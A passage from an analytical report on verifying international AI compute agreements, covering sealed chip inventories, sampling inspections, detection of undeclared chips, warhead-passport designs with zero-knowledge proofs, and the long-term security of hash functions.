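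Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and cryptographic attestation as confirmation. Each chip holds a unique secret key. The inspector sends the chip a fresh random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. A dummy has no key, but one with a network connection could forward the number to the real chip abroad and return its answer, so inspectors would have to disconnect the server or time the reply.

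Garwin had a simpler defence against counterfeit tags on tanks. The inspecting side would issue additional tags, and the owner would have to bond each one to an existing tag and report the two numbers as a pair. An owner who had two tanks with the same tag number would receive only one new tag for them.

### Chips inside servers

Inspectors will rarely see an accelerator itself, because it sits under a heat sink inside a server, often with seven others. Opening a server takes it out of service, so inspectors would normally read the accelerators' identifiers electronically and open only a few servers as a check.

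Inspectors already at a server may as well read all eight identifiers, so 38 servers would give them 304 chips. But this repeats the problem of the 50 halls on a smaller scale. If the owner replaces whole servers with dummies, the eight chips in a server are effectively one observation, and checking 38 servers gives only a 32% chance of finding a 1% violation.

Broken chips cannot answer an attestation request, so an owner could claim that a dummy was a dead chip. Failure rates help inspectors judge such claims. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study at an American supercomputing centre in which operators physically replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 GPUs a year. If each dead chip waited a month for replacement, a random sample of 299 would contain a dead chip only about a tenth of the time, and two or more less than 1% of the time. The study covered only about five replacements a year, so its rate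 is uncertain, but an owner with five dead chips in a sample of 299 would need a good explanation. The inspectors could seal those chips in bags and send them to a laboratory.

### Honest mistakes

Owners will also make mistakes. A technician may swap two servers without updating the list, or mistype a serial number. Sealing the record preserves the error, so the record opens correctly but does not match the chip.

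If 0.5% of an honest owner's records contain errors, a sample of 299 will include at least one 78% of the time. If inspectors treated any discrepancy as a violation, they would therefore accuse most honest owners. The parties could instead agree to tolerate a few errors, but inspectors would then need a larger sample. Suppose they check 1,000 records and raise an alarm if ten or more are wrong. An honest owner with a 0.5% error rate would trigger a false alarm about 3% of the time, while an owner with the same error rate that had also falsified 1% of its records would be caught about 93% of the time.

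A tolerance for errors also makes some cheating possible, so the rules should distinguish between kinds of error. If a missing chip turns up in the next rack, the record was probably a mistake. If nobody can find it, a low error rate elsewhere does not excuse its absence. The inspectors could give the owner a few hours to locate the chip while the site stays frozen, and log the discrepancy and the outcome.

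### Visits, cameras and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald rate several ways to check where exported chips are. The first two ratings below are their qualitative judgements, and the last column summarises what they write about cost, which they did not rate separately.

| Method | Effectiveness | Access required | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | High, with a lot of labour |
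| Video from installed cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, for setup only | Lower than a visit |
| Live walkthrough directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Lower than a visit |
| Return of randomly chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive | No travel, but secure storage and trained staff |

The high rating for on-site inspection means that the method is difficult to evade, even for a well-resourced, state-linked opponent. Given the dummy servers, that rating seems right only if the inspectors test the equipment. A visit in which they only read labels probably deserves a lower rating than a video session with attestation.

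The main weakness of video is that software can now generate a convincing fake feed in real time. Avellar and Grunewald propose that auditors give unexpected instructions, such as asking staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack. Installed cameras could carry cryptographic certificates, and each could be in view of another so that nobody could tamper with one without being seen. These measures make a fake harder to produce but do not rule it out.

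Video makes it practical to check chips in every hall. Staff in all 50 halls could show inspectors the 299 selected chips over a few days, with each chip answering an attestation request, and inspectors could visit only the halls where something looked wrong. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar division of labour, with on-site inspections mainly for high-risk exports. The owner would still give up some privacy, since the camera would show the racks and layout on the way to each chip.

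An owner who returns the selected chips for inspection does not have to show inspectors the building. The owner would have 24 to 48 hours to send each chip to a place such as a nearby US embassy, which would make it hard to bring back a chip that had been moved abroad. Avellar and Grunewald expect these returns to add only a small fraction to the replacements that data centres already make, but the fraction depends on the size of the fleet. At a replacement rate of 0.45%, the owner of the 50 halls replaces about 225 chips a year, so returning 299 would more than double the number removed. For a country with a million chips and some 4,500 replacements a year, the same sample would add about 7%.

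## Detecting chips that were never declared

Inspectors can sample from the sealed records or from the chips in declared data centres, but neither method can find a chip at an address the owner left out. Suppose an owner seals true records for 12,000 accelerators in a declared data centre and keeps another 3,000 in an undeclared warehouse. Every record the inspectors open will match its chip, so the owner will pass as easily as an honest one.

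Hiding chips is probably the most worrying way to cheat on an AI agreement, because a hidden stock matters more as the declared one shrinks. Suppose a country with a million chips agrees to destroy 90% of them. If it leaves 50,000 off the list, it declares 950,000, destroys 855,000 and keeps 145,000, which is 45% more than the 100,000 it promised. As dangerous AI comes to need less computing power, Koopmanschap and Barten expect searching for hidden chips to become unworkable sooner than monitoring declared chips or tracking new ones.

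### Naming a suspected site

Philippe and colleagues answer the objection with a challenge procedure. If the United States thinks it has detected banned activity in North Korea, it names the coordinates, and North Korea opens the leaf for that place. If the leaf describes a site, the two sides plan an inspection for later. If the leaf is empty, North Korea must accept a special inspection to show that nothing prohibited is happening there.

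Iran's conduct in 2009 shows why the list has to be sealed beforehand. Iran told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) about a secret enrichment plant shortly before Western governments announced its existence. According to a report that Baker quotes, Iran did so only after learning that Western intelligence had discovered the plant. If Iran had sealed a list of its facilities years earlier, opening one leaf would have shown whether the list included the plant.

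A challenge over chips could name a building or a serial number, though nobody has published such a procedure. Naming a building would work the same way as naming a place in North Korea. Naming a serial number is less useful because it doesn't give inspectors an address to visit. For example, American officials with a manufacturer's sales records could ask a country about 5,000 chips that a local distributor had bought, and the country might prove that 400 of them were not on its list. Those 400 could be abroad, in a scrapyard or running in a basement.

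### The declaring party's gamble

Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of exposure gives North Korea a reason to declare everything from the start. Its officials have to write the list without knowing which sites American satellites and informants have already found, and any site they leave out might be one of them.

This argument is stronger the more sites a government wants to hide. Suppose the government puts the chance that its rival knows about any one hidden site at 20%. If it hides five sites, and the chances are independent, the rival has a 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, chance of knowing about at least one. If it hides only one, the chance is 20%, and hiding it is a bad bet only if the harm from getting caught would be more than four times the gain from getting away with it. The argument is therefore much weaker against a single secret hall, which can still hold thousands of chips.

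### Good concealment and weak intelligence

A 20% chance of discovery may be an overestimate for a small site. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how cooling equipment, a data centre's most visible feature, becomes less distinctive as the site gets smaller.

| Size in H100s | Power | Cooling equipment visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, unusual for a building of this size |
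| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Ordinary outdoor air-conditioning units beside a 12-metre container |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an automated classifier of satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. This evidence does not account for deliberate concealment. They cannot rule out that an owner could hide a facility with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though they think the larger one would be difficult to conceal.

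Some banned work needs few chips. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an analysis which found that developers worked out about half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size.

The procedure also depends on the inspecting party having a suspected site to name. Baker counts four states where the IAEA investigated sites that turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, the agency acted mainly or entirely on tips from national intelligence services. In Iraq, it had exceptional powers after the Gulf War. Baker found no case in which the agency's ordinary procedures had led it to such a facility first. A state without good intelligence, either its own or shared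 by an ally, could make few useful challenges.

People may be a better source of evidence than satellites. Scher and colleagues point out that a data centre involves researchers, operators, hardware vendors and air-conditioning technicians, any of whom might reveal an undeclared site in an interview. They also suggest that police pose as buyers or sellers of chips to get inside smuggling networks.

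### Refusals and harmless explanations

Even a well-founded suspicion may not lead to an inspection. The IAEA can request special inspections, but Baker finds that it rarely does so, because governments widely consider them appropriate only when there is already credible evidence of a violation. The agency did not carry one out in Syria after Israel bombed a building that news outlets suspected of housing a reactor. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility, which the inspected state has no right to refuse, but according to Scher, no member has ever used this power.

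*Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that other parties could presume that an uncooperative state is in violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. If a state refused to admit inspectors to a site, an empty leaf would strengthen that presumption, because the state would already have proved that the site was undeclared.

A cooperative state can offer an innocent explanation instead. Syria told the IAEA that some suspicious material was for radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as filtering acid. A chip owner could more plausibly claim that a windowless building with a heavy, constant power supply is a cryptocurrency mine. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count of 137 such mines in the United States alone, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts.

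Inspectors can confirm a report of undeclared chips only if they arrive while the chips are still there. Servers are easier to remove than a nuclear reactor and leave no radioactive traces. Ten thousand accelerators fit in 1,250 servers weighing about 160 tonnes in total, or roughly seven lorry loads. Philippe and colleagues set no deadline for the special inspection. For chips, it would have to take place within hours, and someone would have to watch the exits until inspectors arrived.

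### What a challenge gives away

The declaring party learns from every challenge what its rival suspects. If only 30 people know about a warehouse, a request to inspect it may be enough to identify the informant. The rival can hide its real suspicions by also requesting inspections of plausible buildings chosen at random, but each decoy takes up inspectors' time and annoys the declaring party.

The declaring party also learns from the absence of challenges. Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance that its rival knows about a hidden hall, and a 90% chance that a rival who knew would challenge it within a year. After a year without a challenge, its estimate that the rival knows falls to about 2%, and it can move more chips into the hall with little fear. If rivals usually held back half of what they knew, the estimate would fall only to 11%. An inspecting party that wants to deter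 cheating should therefore hold back some of its suspicions, even though real violations would then go unchallenged for longer.

Challenges also put an honest declaring party at risk, because each one that leads to a declared site confirms a target. A rival with unlimited challenges could keep checking locations until it had the whole inventory. Philippe and colleagues set no limit, but an agreement would need one. New START, the 2010 treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. If a state had 150 sites and half of its rival's guesses were right, 18 challenges a year would confirm nine sites a year, or 45 in five years.

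A flat quota counts a well-founded challenge the same as a speculative one. It might be better to count a challenge against the inspecting party's quota only if it fails to expose an undeclared site. The inspecting party would then save its challenges for places it seriously suspected, and a state that was hiding a great deal could not simply wait for the quota to run out.

### Counting from the outside

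Inspectors can also look for hidden chips without naming any site. They add up the chips a country has made and imported, subtract those it has exported or scrapped, and compare the result with the number on the sealed list. Harack and colleagues reason that when the supply of chips is finite and known, every chip an inspector accounts for leaves fewer that could be in use elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten apply this reasoning to the global supply. They expect investigators could trace all but about a million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, and treat that remainder as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

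The comparison needs a declared total that the government cannot change later. An unpadded table already provides one. In a padded tree, the hash at each fork could also cover the number of chips below it. The root would then fix the total, and inspectors could check the addition along every path the owner opened. But each opening would also reveal how many chips the neighbouring branches contained.

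The outside total could come from several kinds of record, and each has its own errors.

A chip factory's capacity sets only a loose upper limit on how many AI chips it makes, because an outsider who knows only the capacity cannot tell how much of it goes to phone chips. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimated that SMIC, the main Chinese chip manufacturer, could process 45,000 advanced silicon wafers a month by the end of 2025 and 80,000 in 2027. It calculated that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, could get millions of its Ascend dies (the pieces of silicon at the heart of its chips) from at most 20,000 wafers a month. Baker suggests putting instruments on the chip-making machines and monitors at the factory gates, which would give an actual count but require the host's consent.

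**Sales.** Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* relies on company disclosures and analysts' estimates. These sources are reasonable for a company that answers to shareholders but much weaker for one that sells to its own government.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The gap of about 50,000 is a good lead but doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of the uncatalogued GPUs may have gone to China.

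**Electricity.** The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) gives a power requirement of just over 10 gigawatts for the 15 million H100 equivalents, or about 0.7 kilowatts each. Koopmanschap and Barten allow 1 kilowatt. A country whose AI data centres draw 1 gigawatt could therefore have the equivalent of 1 million H100s or nearly 1.5 million, depending largely on how new its chips are.

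All of these would miss a secret factory. Harack and colleagues answer that a country can't use the money and engineers it puts into known factories for secret ones, which at least limits the scale of secret production. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a covert factory for frontier chips infeasible today because of its size and complexity.

### How far the estimates disagree

Estimates of Chinese production show how rough the totals are. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024 and would ship 805,000 in 2025, according to The Decoder. Bloomberg's estimate for 2025 differed from SemiAnalysis's by about 50%.

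Some of the confusion is about units. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* describes a plan, first reported by Bloomberg, to make 600,000 of Huawei's 910C chips in 2026 and up to 1.6 million dies across all models. Each 910C contains two dies, so counting dies instead of finished chips can double the figure. Huawei had also stockpiled more than 2.9 million dies made by TSMC, so its shipments in a given year are a poor guide to what Chinese factories produced that year.

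Memory might be easier to count. The Decoder identifies high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the dies in an accelerator, as Huawei's real bottleneck. Koopmanschap and Barten name only three companies that make it.

The uncertainty is greater for smuggled chips. Epoch AI, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the newsletter ChinaTalk have estimated how many reached China. The ranges in the table are 90% confidence intervals.

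| Estimate | Chips smuggled in 2024 | Total through 2025, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 140,000 (20,000 to 800,000) | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |

The central figures are fairly close, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate, and Epoch AI modelled part of its estimate on the CNAS one. Epoch AI's range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. It assumed between 10% and 80%, with a middle value of 25% based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

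Epoch AI's range is 1.3 million H100 equivalents wide, 130 times the size of a cluster of 10,000. If a country's declared total fell far below every outside estimate, other countries would have reason to question it, but a country could hide 10,000 or even 100,000 chips and stay within the margin of error. Intelligence agencies may have better estimates, and governments could narrow the range by giving rivals access to their manufacturers' records, if the rivals trusted those records.

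Owners of smuggled chips also have a particular reason not to declare them, because doing so would mean admitting to the smuggling. An agreement would probably have to include amnesty for the buyers to get these chips declared.

### Matching sellers with buyers

Each chip sale should leave one record with the seller and another with the buyer, so comparing the two could reveal chips that one side left out. The secretariat of the Chemical Weapons Convention has made this kind of comparison for years. Member states declare their yearly imports and exports of certain chemicals with both industrial and military uses, and the secretariat checks one country's exports against another's imports.

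*MATCH 2.0* (Vestergaard, McAllister and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Stimson Center in Washington, found discrepancies in 66% of declared chemical transfers in 2017, 74% in 2020 and 75% in 2023. Many of the causes are mundane. Companies misplace decimal points, enter the wrong registry number or fail to notice that a mixture contains a listed chemical. Some name the country where they signed the contract instead of the one that received the goods. Some governments count export permits and never hear that the shipment was cancelled. Resolving a discrepancy can take from several months to more than a year.

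This much noise makes smuggling harder to detect. If five of 1,000 transfers involve diversion and 750 of the honest ones also show discrepancies, an investigator who picks a discrepancy at random has less than a 1% chance of finding a diversion. If better records cut the innocent discrepancies to 50, the chance rises to one in 11. Vestergaard and colleagues make the same point in reply to critics who accused them of balancing the books for its own sake.

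MATCH, a prototype by Vestergaard and colleagues, is a shared ledger in which the exporter and importer both enter each shipment, and the software flags any mismatch before the figures reach a government. Exporters see only their outgoing shipments and importers only their incoming ones, and a Merkle tree makes later alterations detectable. The organisations that tried it, including twelve national authorities, used invented countries and companies, so the trials did not measure how far MATCH would reduce the real discrepancy rate. Vestergaard and colleagues do not intend it to catch deliberate smuggling.

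A version for chips could hide more, though this design is only a sketch. At each sale, the seller and buyer agree on a salt for every chip. Each hashes the salt with the chip's serial number and sends the digest to a matching office, which pairs identical digests without learning which chips they represent. If only one side sends a digest, the office asks both about it. The buyer also puts the digest in the chip's sealed record, so inspectors can pick a completed sale and demand the matching record.

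The two sides should hash each chip separately, not each shipment. If they hashed whole shipments, the hashes of "500 chips" and "498 chips" would not match, but the office could not tell from them how many chips were missing. With one hash per chip, the office would see 498 matching pairs and two unmatched hashes.

Chips should be easier to match than chemicals because they are counted in whole units, carry serial numbers and don't get mixed. But chip buyers also sign contracts in one country for delivery to another. The 75% rate is best read as a warning about letting nearly 200 governments write their own reporting rules. A chip agreement with few members and one set of rules should do better.

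Matching records cannot catch a seller and buyer who collude. A front company can confirm every chip it receives and then send them all to China, and the records will still match. They can also match falsely when a state-controlled manufacturer supplies a ministry in its own country, because the government under inspection controls both sets. The method is most useful for chips that cross a border between states with no interest in covering for each other.

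### What an early seal still adds

Sealing a list of chips is most useful before anyone has begun to hide them. From then on, a government that wants a secret cluster has to take chips from declared sites or obtain new ones without declaring them. If it takes declared chips, the sealed list will still contain their records. Moving 10,000 chips out of a million-chip register would make 1% of its records false, and opening a few hundred records at random would probably reveal this. New chips have to come from a factory or across a border, and tracking them there is easier than searching a country for existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if this tracking worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only when a country joined.

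The seal is much less effective against chips that the government hid before computing the root. But it keeps the omission on record, so an informant who comes forward in the sixth year can still expose it. The officials who compiled the list may know what they left out, and an agreement could reward them for reporting it. Scher suggests using the American programme for reporting securities fraud as a model. It gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

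Late discovery is less useful for chips than for warheads. If a hidden cluster has a 10% chance of discovery each year, the cumulative chance reaches 41% after five years and 65% after ten. A warhead is still dangerous after ten years, but newer accelerators will have far outclassed a chip of that age, and its owner may have finished the forbidden work long before then.

An owner caught with an unlisted chip can also claim that it arrived after the list was sealed. The factory's records can show that the chip existed by that date, but not that it was in the country. This excuse fails only if the agreement also requires owners to report later arrivals.

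An early seal therefore protects well against later diversion but poorly against a stock that already exists, so the date of the first root is very important. Philippe and colleagues suggest that a state could commit to its declaration even before negotiations start. That would be the best time for chips, because a government that first hears about a register at the start of two years of talks has two years to build a hidden stock.

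## Keeping a sealed inventory valid for years

A root fixes a list as it stood on one day, and a list of chips soon goes out of date. Suppose a country has a million accelerators and each stays in service for five years. Owners then retire about 550 chips a day and buy as many to replace them, not counting moves and repairs. After 18 days, 1% of the sealed records describe chips that are no longer in service. A sample of 299 openings would probably include at least one such record, so inspectors could no longer tell an honest owner from a cheat.

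### New lists or new records

The simplest remedy is to seal the whole list again at regular intervals, such as the 90 days in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. The owner should draw new salts each time. If the owner reused the old salts, an unchanged site would keep the same site root, and an inspector who saw that root in both January and April would know that nobody had added or removed a chip.

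An owner could exploit the time between roots by taking 10,000 chips out of a declared hall the day after sealing the list, running them at a secret site for 80 days and returning them before the next root. Both lists would be accurate on their dates, as with the month-end troop limits in the Vietnam War. Surprise visits would catch some of this, but the owner could explain any missing chips as a legitimate move since the last root.

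Alternatively, the owner can send a new commitment whenever someone installs, moves or scraps an item. If inspectors find a chip out of place, they can ask for the commitment that covers the move, and the owner cannot backdate one.

### One log for every root

A state that issues many roots can also give different roots to different people, which cryptographers call a split view. Suppose two rivals inspect the same state, and the state believes that only one of them knows about a certain site. It could give that rival the root of a complete list and the other the root of a list without the site. Every opening would succeed for both rivals.

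A public log of roots lets inspectors detect changes to earlier roots, provided they compare what they see. The log is a Merkle tree with one leaf for each root, in order of date. Suppose it has four entries, A to D, and an inspector has kept the tree's top value, T. The state then adds E and F. To prove that the first four entries are unchanged, the state supplies the hash of E and F. The inspector joins T to this hash, hashes the result, and should get the new top value. If the state had altered entry B, the values would not match. For a log with one root a day for 30 years, the same proof takes at most about 14 hashes.

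Two inspectors with the same top value must have the same log, and they can compare the 64 characters in a short telephone call. If the values differ and the state has signed both, the inspectors have proof of the deception. Inspectors from hostile countries might never make the call, so it is safer to publish the value somewhere hard to alter. In 1995 the time-stamping company Surety began printing a weekly hash in the classified pages of *The New York Times* for this purpose.

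The log also prevents a state from changing its past declarations. If a state claims in 2031 that a chip has been in the same hall since 2029, inspectors can ask it to open that chip's record under the 2029 root, which the state can no longer replace.

### A passport for each warhead

The most detailed published design for continuous updates is the "warhead passport" that Perry developed with Daniil Zhukov. A passport is a chain of records for one warhead, and the owner adds a record each time someone moves, services or dismantles the weapon. The table lists the passport's fields and adds possible equivalents for a chip, which are not part of the original design.

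| Field | Warhead | Chip (by analogy) |
|---|---|---|
| Date and time | When the event happened | The same |
| Location | Base, depot or factory | Data centre and hall |
| Status | Active, in reserve, inactive | Running, in storage, scrapped |
| Secondary component | ID of the weapon's second stage | Electronic chip ID |
| Two limited-life components | IDs of the tritium bottle and battery | IDs of the server and circuit board |
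| Operation | Transport, safety check, dismantlement | Installation, repair, resale |
| Personnel | People responsible | Technician or haulier |
| Exception, and the reason for it | A flag and an explanation if the event broke a rule | The same |
| Previous hash | Root of the warhead's last record | Root of the chip's last record |

The owner hashes each field with its own salt and builds a small Merkle tree over the results. The root of this tree is the commitment to the record. Each record also contains the previous record's root, so an altered record would no longer match the root stored in the next one.

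At agreed intervals, the inspecting party picks a commitment and names the fields it wants to see. In an example by Perry and Zhukov, the United States marks a warhead at the Pantex plant in Texas as inactive and sends Russia a commitment. After servicing the warhead, it sends a second commitment. Russia later asks for the location, operation and previous hash in the second record, and learns that it describes maintenance at Pantex. The previous hash matches the first commitment, so Russia also learns, without opening the first record, that it places the same warhead at Pantex with inactive status. When the parties agree on what to open, they have to allow for what each opening implies about the records before and after it.

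Until the owner opens a previous hash, the other side sees only a stream of unrelated values. Perry and Zhukov conclude that this hides even the number of warheads. However, in their setup phase each side hands over a commitment to every warhead's initial record, and the other side could count those commitments. The owner would have to add dummy commitments during setup to keep the total secret.

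### Proving that an update followed the rules

The owner sends each commitment with a zkSNARK, a very short zero-knowledge proof that the change from the last record to the new one followed the treaty's rules. The proof reveals neither record. Perry and Zhukov drew up sample rules with retired American officials who had worked on the two countries' inventory systems. Each record must be dated later than the one before, and its location must be on an agreed list. After a change of custodian, the next American record must be an inventory check. Moving a warhead to a missile at the Minot or Malmstrom base may take no more than six hours.

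Honest owners will sometimes break such rules. Perry and Zhukov imagine a Russian train journey that should take 72 to 80 hours but loses a day to a blizzard. Russia cannot prove that the journey complied, so it proves that it has flagged an exception, and opens the flag and the explanation. The United States accepts the explanation or refers the case to a joint commission.

Groth16, the chosen proof system, needs public parameters that the parties generate at the start. Anyone who knew the secret numbers used to generate those parameters could forge proofs. Both sides should contribute secret numbers and destroy them afterwards, because a forger would need every contribution.

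The proofs leave two gaps. First, they cover only the updates an owner sends. If a crew moves a warhead without recording it, the inspecting party receives no proof to check. The owner then has to leave the false location in the inventory or invent a journey that fits the permitted times, and an inspection or a satellite might expose either.

The other gap is that two records can follow the same predecessor, because each proof covers only one record and its predecessor. An owner could split a passport into two histories, one ending at a declared base and the other at a secret one, and open whichever suited the inspection. The digital currency Zcash prevents people from spending a coin twice by requiring the spender to publish a one-time tag that anyone can recognise if it appears again but nobody can trace to a coin. Requiring a similar tag for each superseded record would close the gap.

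### What the prototype measured

Perry and Zhukov wrote the whole system in software and ran it on rented cloud computers. The figures below are averages over 92 Russian and 59 American test cases, and the results for the two sides were almost identical.

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Preparing the data for a proof | About 4 minutes 25 seconds |
| Generating the proof | About 33 minutes |
| Verifying the proof | About 23 milliseconds |
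| Size of the proof | 384 bytes |

They also calculate that an inspecting party receiving 10,000 updates a day for 30 years would have to store about 22.3 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. This assumes the party discards each proof after checking it. Keeping all the proofs would add about 42 gigabytes, but the parties should keep them because an owner cannot always be relied on to produce a proof again years later.

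The owner has much more work to do. At 37 minutes per update, 10,000 updates a day would occupy about 260 of the test machines around the clock. A government could afford that, and a different hash function would reduce the computation. Perry and Zhukov cite figures of about 826,000 constraints, the basic equations of a zkSNARK, for a proof about one leaf of a SHA-256 tree. The same proof needs about 4,050 with Poseidon, a hash function designed for such proofs. Poseidon is much newer, so cryptographers have had less time to look for weaknesses.

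The tests involved no warheads or inspectors. The records, rules and component numbers were invented, though the team tried to make them realistic. The team demonstrated a prototype to the State Department in 2023. The tests show that the computation is practical, but not whether military staff would record events on time or how easily a determined government could cheat.

### Applying it to chips

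The number of updates would be manageable for chips. If the country with a million accelerators recorded three events when each chip arrived and two when it left, it would send an average of about 2,700 updates a day, and proving them would take about 70 of the test machines. But chips arrive in bulk, and proving a separate installation record for each chip in a new 100,000-chip campus would take about 62,000 machine-hours. Owners would therefore want a single proof for a whole delivery.

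The passport also has a practical drawback: when an inspector wants to see a chip's latest record during a visit, the owner could open an older one, and the inspector could not tell that a later one existed.

A daily root would solve this, though no published design combines the two ideas. Each night the owner would put the hash of the chip's latest record in that chip's leaf of the serial-number index described earlier, then add the index's new root to the public log. The inspector would accept only the record whose hash is in the latest index, which would also rule out a second history for the same chip. An investigator could still follow the links between records to trace a chip back through its resales and repairs.

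This version could start without zero-knowledge proofs. Inspectors would check that the records they opened followed the rules, and the parties could later add proofs for the few rules that matter most, such as a ban on moving chips to a site outside an agreed list. Sampling catches rare violations less reliably than a proof for every update, but both sides would have far less software to trust.

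### What the timing gives away

A stream of sealed updates still reveals when events happen. If a satellite photographs a convoy leaving a base and a commitment arrives a few minutes later, an analyst can guess what the commitment describes. Perry and Zhukov acknowledge that satellite observations could strengthen such guesses. Their system makes the problem worse by requiring a commitment as soon as each event occurs.

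For chips, the number of updates would probably reveal more than their timing. A burst of 100,000 updates in one month would reveal a new data centre before its owner announced it, and a steady trickle would let a competitor estimate how often the owner's hardware fails.

Owners can hide how many events occur and when by sending a fixed number of commitments at a fixed time. Suppose a state averages 40 warhead events a day and sends 100 commitments every midnight, using dummies to make up the difference. On a day with 130 events, 30 wait until the next night. The rival sees 100 values every day, whether the force is idle or dispersing in a crisis.

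The dummies need proofs too, because they have to look genuine. The owner would have to prove that each commitment contained either a lawful event or a dummy, and Perry and Zhukov's rules do not provide for that choice. Proving 60 dummies a day, at 37 minutes each, would occupy between one and two machines full time. An exception would still stand out, because the owner opens part of it at once, and the other side would learn from the explanation about the blizzard that a warhead was on a train that week.

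The other drawback is delay. An inspector who arrives at noon may find a warhead that moved at nine, when the commitment recording the move is not yet due. The owner should therefore seal all waiting records at the start of a visit, before it knows what the inspectors want to see.

A fixed quota handles bulk deliveries badly. If the chip owner sent 5,000 commitments a day and normally needed 2,700 of them, the 100,000 installation records for a new campus would take about six weeks to clear. The daily root avoids this delay because it is 32 bytes long whether one chip has moved or 100,000. If the tree keeps a constant size and the owner draws fresh salts, the root completely hides the volume of activity. Daily roots are therefore the better choice for chips, where a delay of a few hours rarely matters.

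### Which side a broken hash would help

A 30-year agreement may last longer than its hash function remains secure. Different attacks help different sides, and the table shows how much computation each would take against SHA-256 if nobody finds a weakness in the function.

| Attack | What the attacker finds | Who gains | Attempts, ordinary computer | Attempts, quantum computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
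| Preimage | An input that matches a given hash | Mainly the inspecting party, which wants to read sealed records | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹²⁸ |
| Second preimage | A substitute for a record already sealed | The declaring party, at any time | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹²⁸ |
| Collision | Two inputs of its own choosing with the same hash | The declaring party, but only before sealing | 2¹²⁸ | About 2⁸⁵ |

Even a successful preimage attack would not show an inspecting party which record was sealed. In the earlier example, there are five billion possible records, each hashed with a 256-bit salt. For most of them, a computer of unlimited power could find a salt that produced the sealed hash, and nothing would distinguish the true record from the others.

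Collisions are the practical danger, because researchers usually find them before other kinds of attack. Researchers published a theoretical collision attack on SHA-1 in 2005, and in 2017 a team produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash. Philippe and colleagues note that experts had expected such a collision for years, and that a new collision attack threatens an old declaration only if it also leads to second preimages. If a state had sealed its list of warheads with SHA-1 in 2001, as Garwin proposed, it still could not swap a record today, because nobody has found a practical second-preimage attack on SHA-1. But a state sealing a new list with SHA-1 could prepare two versions of a record with the same hash and choose later which one to disclose.

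An owner might also have secretly known of an attack when it sealed the list, so a public break casts some doubt on declarations from the years just before it.

### Two hash functions at once

The United States and Russia each suspect the other's cryptographic standards of containing hidden weaknesses. Perry and Zhukov therefore compute every hash with both the American SHA-256 and a Russian standard from 1994, and concatenate the two results. A cheat would need a forged record that matched both hashes. Using two hashes roughly doubles the size of each opening. The prototype used the 1994 standard because reference software was available. Russia has replaced that standard, and Perry and Zhukov say the prototype could easily use the newer one.

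A weakness in one function leaves the combination binding but not necessarily hiding, so they go too far in suggesting that it stays secure. The other side receives both results and can learn whatever either function leaks about its input. An American official who suspected a trapdoor in the Russian function would have good reason to object to publishing its output for every American warhead.

Philippe and colleagues suggest a better way to combine the two functions, called a robust multi-property combiner. It preserves each property, including secrecy, as long as at least one of the functions has it. The calculation is more complicated and would make zero-knowledge proofs even slower.

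### Resealing under a new hash

If the parties begin to doubt a hash function, the owner can seal the same records again with another, as Philippe and colleagues propose to guard against collisions. The owner has to rebuild the tree from the records themselves, because hashing the old root with the new function would prove only that the root existed when it was rehashed. Anyone who could forge a record under the old function could still do so.

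When the parties reseal the inventory with a new hash function, each new leaf should contain the old record and its old salt. When the owner opens a leaf, the inspector can check it against both the old and new roots to confirm that the owner did not edit the record during the switch. This check is convincing only while the old function still resists second-preimage attacks, so the parties have to reseal early. With SHA-1, they would have had 12 years between the first theoretical attack and the first collision.

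Institutions can easily waste a long notice period. Hurst (2026) recalls in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* that the US government gave its agencies until December 2009 to add signatures to their internet addresses, and that some federal domains still lack them. An agreement should therefore set out the resealing procedure from the start, including who can demand it and how soon the owner must comply, and the parties should rehearse it once before they need it.

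### Quantum computers and the warnings of late 2026

Quantum computers would do little to weaken a well-chosen 256-bit hash. Finding a preimage would take 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is still far out of reach. Finding a collision would take 2⁸⁵, but the method needs a quantum memory with about as many entries, which nobody knows how to build. Parties that want a wider margin can use a 384-bit or 512-bit hash.

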